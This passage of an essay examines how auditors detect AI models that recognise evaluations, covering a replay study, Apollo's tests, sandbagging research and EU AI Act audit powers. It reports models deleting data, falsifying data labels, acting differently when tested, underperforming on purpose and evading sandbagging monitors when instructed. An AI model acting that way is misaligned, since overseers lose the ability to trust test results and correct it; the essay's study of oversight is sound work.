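The developer has records of real use, and OpenAI used them to build a more realistic comparison. It took 54,218 past tasks from its own employees' work in Codex, kept each conversation up to the final turn, and had GPT-6 Astra and its predecessor GPT-5.6 Sol each write a new ending. A third model simulated software tools' replies. A monitor then flagged serious misbehaviour, such as deleting stored data without asking.

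Astra received 34 serious flags, 53 per cent fewer than Sol's 73. But Astra's reasoning mentioned an evaluation in 9.6 per cent of tasks, against 2.8 per cent for Sol and 0.76 per cent in the original work, so the replay was not quite convincing. When OpenAI asked another model to pick the real ending from a pair, it chose Astra's simulated ending 42.6 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected for a perfect imitation.

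To check whether awareness of being tested explained Astra's better record, OpenAI compared the two models only on tasks where neither model's reasoning showed signs of that awareness. The difference remained, at about 57 per cent. Awareness stated in the reasoning is therefore unlikely to explain the improvement, but awareness that the reasoning didn't reveal still could. An outside tester would struggle to repeat this comparison because OpenAI holds the records.

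Apollo was more cautious about its own results. In one scenario, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for Sol. But Apollo concluded that low rates of misbehaviour did not provide substantial evidence for or against Astra's alignment, because Astra recognised so many of the tests and Apollo had only three days to run them.

The detection formula from the section on numbers of tests supports that caution. Suppose a model would misbehave in 1 per cent of real runs but responds to only 1 test in 100 as if it were real use. It would then misbehave in 1 test in 10,000, and even 20,000 tests would have about a one in seven chance of detecting no misbehaviour.

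### Deliberate underperformance

A low score on a test for dangerous abilities can be convenient, since a model that seems unable to help with a cyberattack needs fewer safeguards. Researchers call deliberate underperformance "sandbagging". A tester who sees only a wrong answer usually can't tell whether the model was unable to give the right one. A score far below chance is suspicious, but a merely poor score could have an innocent explanation. OpenAI concedes that it would be difficult to determine conclusively from a model's actions alone whether it is sandbagging.

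Published exercises have not produced a reliable way to detect such models. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), one team trained five models, some of which underperformed under certain conditions, and a second team could not reliably tell which ones, even with access to the models' internals. Further training on the tested task restored the underperforming models' full performance, but it sometimes improved the other models too, so an improvement did not prove sandbagging. This method also requires training the model, which a tester who can only send queries cannot do.

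OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra, when instructed to underperform, could do so without being caught by monitors designed to detect it. This is not evidence that the model underperforms without being instructed to, but it weakens any argument that a low score must be genuine because the monitors detected nothing.

### What an auditor gains from more access

These problems strengthen the case that Casper and colleagues made in 2024, that black-box access is insufficient for a rigorous audit. Their argument also covers what they call "outside-the-box" access, which means information about how a developer built, tested and deployed the model. Each level of access would add something to the search for evaluation awareness:

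| Access | What the auditor can examine | Use in this search |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Inputs and outputs | Compare behaviour on test-like and use-like inputs |
| Grey-box | Part of the internals, such as word probabilities | Detect shifts too small to change the answer |
| White-box | Parameters and internal activity | Suppress signs of recognition and repeat the test; retrain the model on the task |
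| Outside-the-box | Training methods, data, internal test results, deployment details | Check whether training rewarded guessing the grader's wishes; compare tests with real use |

Written reasoning is hard to place in this table because the model produces it as text, but developers often withhold it. Apollo could read Astra's reasoning for two of its three days but had no access to GPT-5.6 Sol's, so it compared Astra with the older GPT-5.5. Reasoning is also becoming less informative. OpenAI found that Astra's reasoning was shorter than Sol's and more often left out the evidence a monitor would need.

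Deeper access costs money, mainly for staff on both sides, and an auditor with three days could not do much with a model's parameters. The value of deeper access is also limited. Anthropic has full access to its own models but has still not published an estimate of how much recognition of an evaluation changes Mythos 5.2's behaviour.

Security is a more serious objection, since anyone who copied the parameters of a powerful model could run it without its safeguards. The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic* reports that when the European Commission was discussing access to advanced models in 2026, journalists asked how it would keep that access from falling into the wrong hands, and its spokesperson promised precautions but gave no details. Casper and colleagues reply that technical, physical and legal safeguards can keep the risk small. For example, an auditor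 could work on the developer's premises or send analysis programs to the developer's computers without holding a copy of the model.

The same arrangements would protect trade secrets, and contracts could forbid auditors to disclose what they learn. But they reveal the auditor's questions to the developer, who could use them to prepare the next model. An oblivious audit hides which answers the auditor reads, but it can't easily accommodate an investigator who wants to explore a model's internals. For that kind of work, the auditor would probably have to write new questions each time, because the developer will have seen the earlier ones. I think this is worth doing for the most capable models, because a secret test is of little use if the model recognises it as a test.

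### The EU's power to evaluate models

Until recently, European regulators could examine the most advanced models only if a company let them. In the spring of 2026, OpenAI offered the European Commission access to GPT-5.5 Cyber, while the Commission had met Anthropic four or five times about its Mythos model without reaching an agreement. Britain's AI Security Institute had already tested Mythos directly.

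Since 2 August 2026, the Commission's AI Office has been able to request technical documentation from providers of general-purpose models, run evaluations, demand corrections and impose fines (Help Net Security, *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*, 2026). It can also interview a company's staff during an investigation, and the Commission was adding 38 people to the office, according to AP's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026). Investigators could learn a developer's purpose from interviews, but not from a model's outputs.

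Article 92 of the AI Act allows the Commission to evaluate a model when the information it has requested is insufficient to judge compliance, or to investigate systemic risks, meaning risks of large-scale harm. The Commission can appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation, and can demand access to the model through programming interfaces or other technical means, including source code.

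A language model's source code mostly describes how to train and run the network, while the learned behaviour is stored in the parameters. Article 92 does not mention parameters, and although the phrase "further appropriate technical means" may be broad enough to include them, a provider could contest that reading. Training records would be just as useful for finding out how a model came to respond differently when tested, and the Commission can request those under a separate power.

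The European Commission first used that power on 29 August 2026. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two sets of requests. One went to companies the Commission did not name and concerned safety, security, independent evaluations and the monitoring of models in use. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. In October the Commission was still reviewing replies, and the requests did not by themselves establish a breach, according to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026).

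No evaluation under Article 92 has become public. One could be under way confidentially, but the European Commission still seems to be working out how to conduct them. In its *Call for participants*, it invites experts to a workshop on "embedded evaluations" of general-purpose models with systemic risk. An earlier workshop covered how qualified and independent outside evaluators should be.

AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk, such as those that score loan applicants, come under different rules. Amendments passed in 2026 postponed the duties for these systems to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for those built into regulated products. Authorities have a conditional right to obtain a high-risk system's source code to check compliance with these duties, so the right will be of little practical use until the duties apply. Until then, an outsider who suspects such a system of behaving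 differently under test will mostly have to rely on its outputs.
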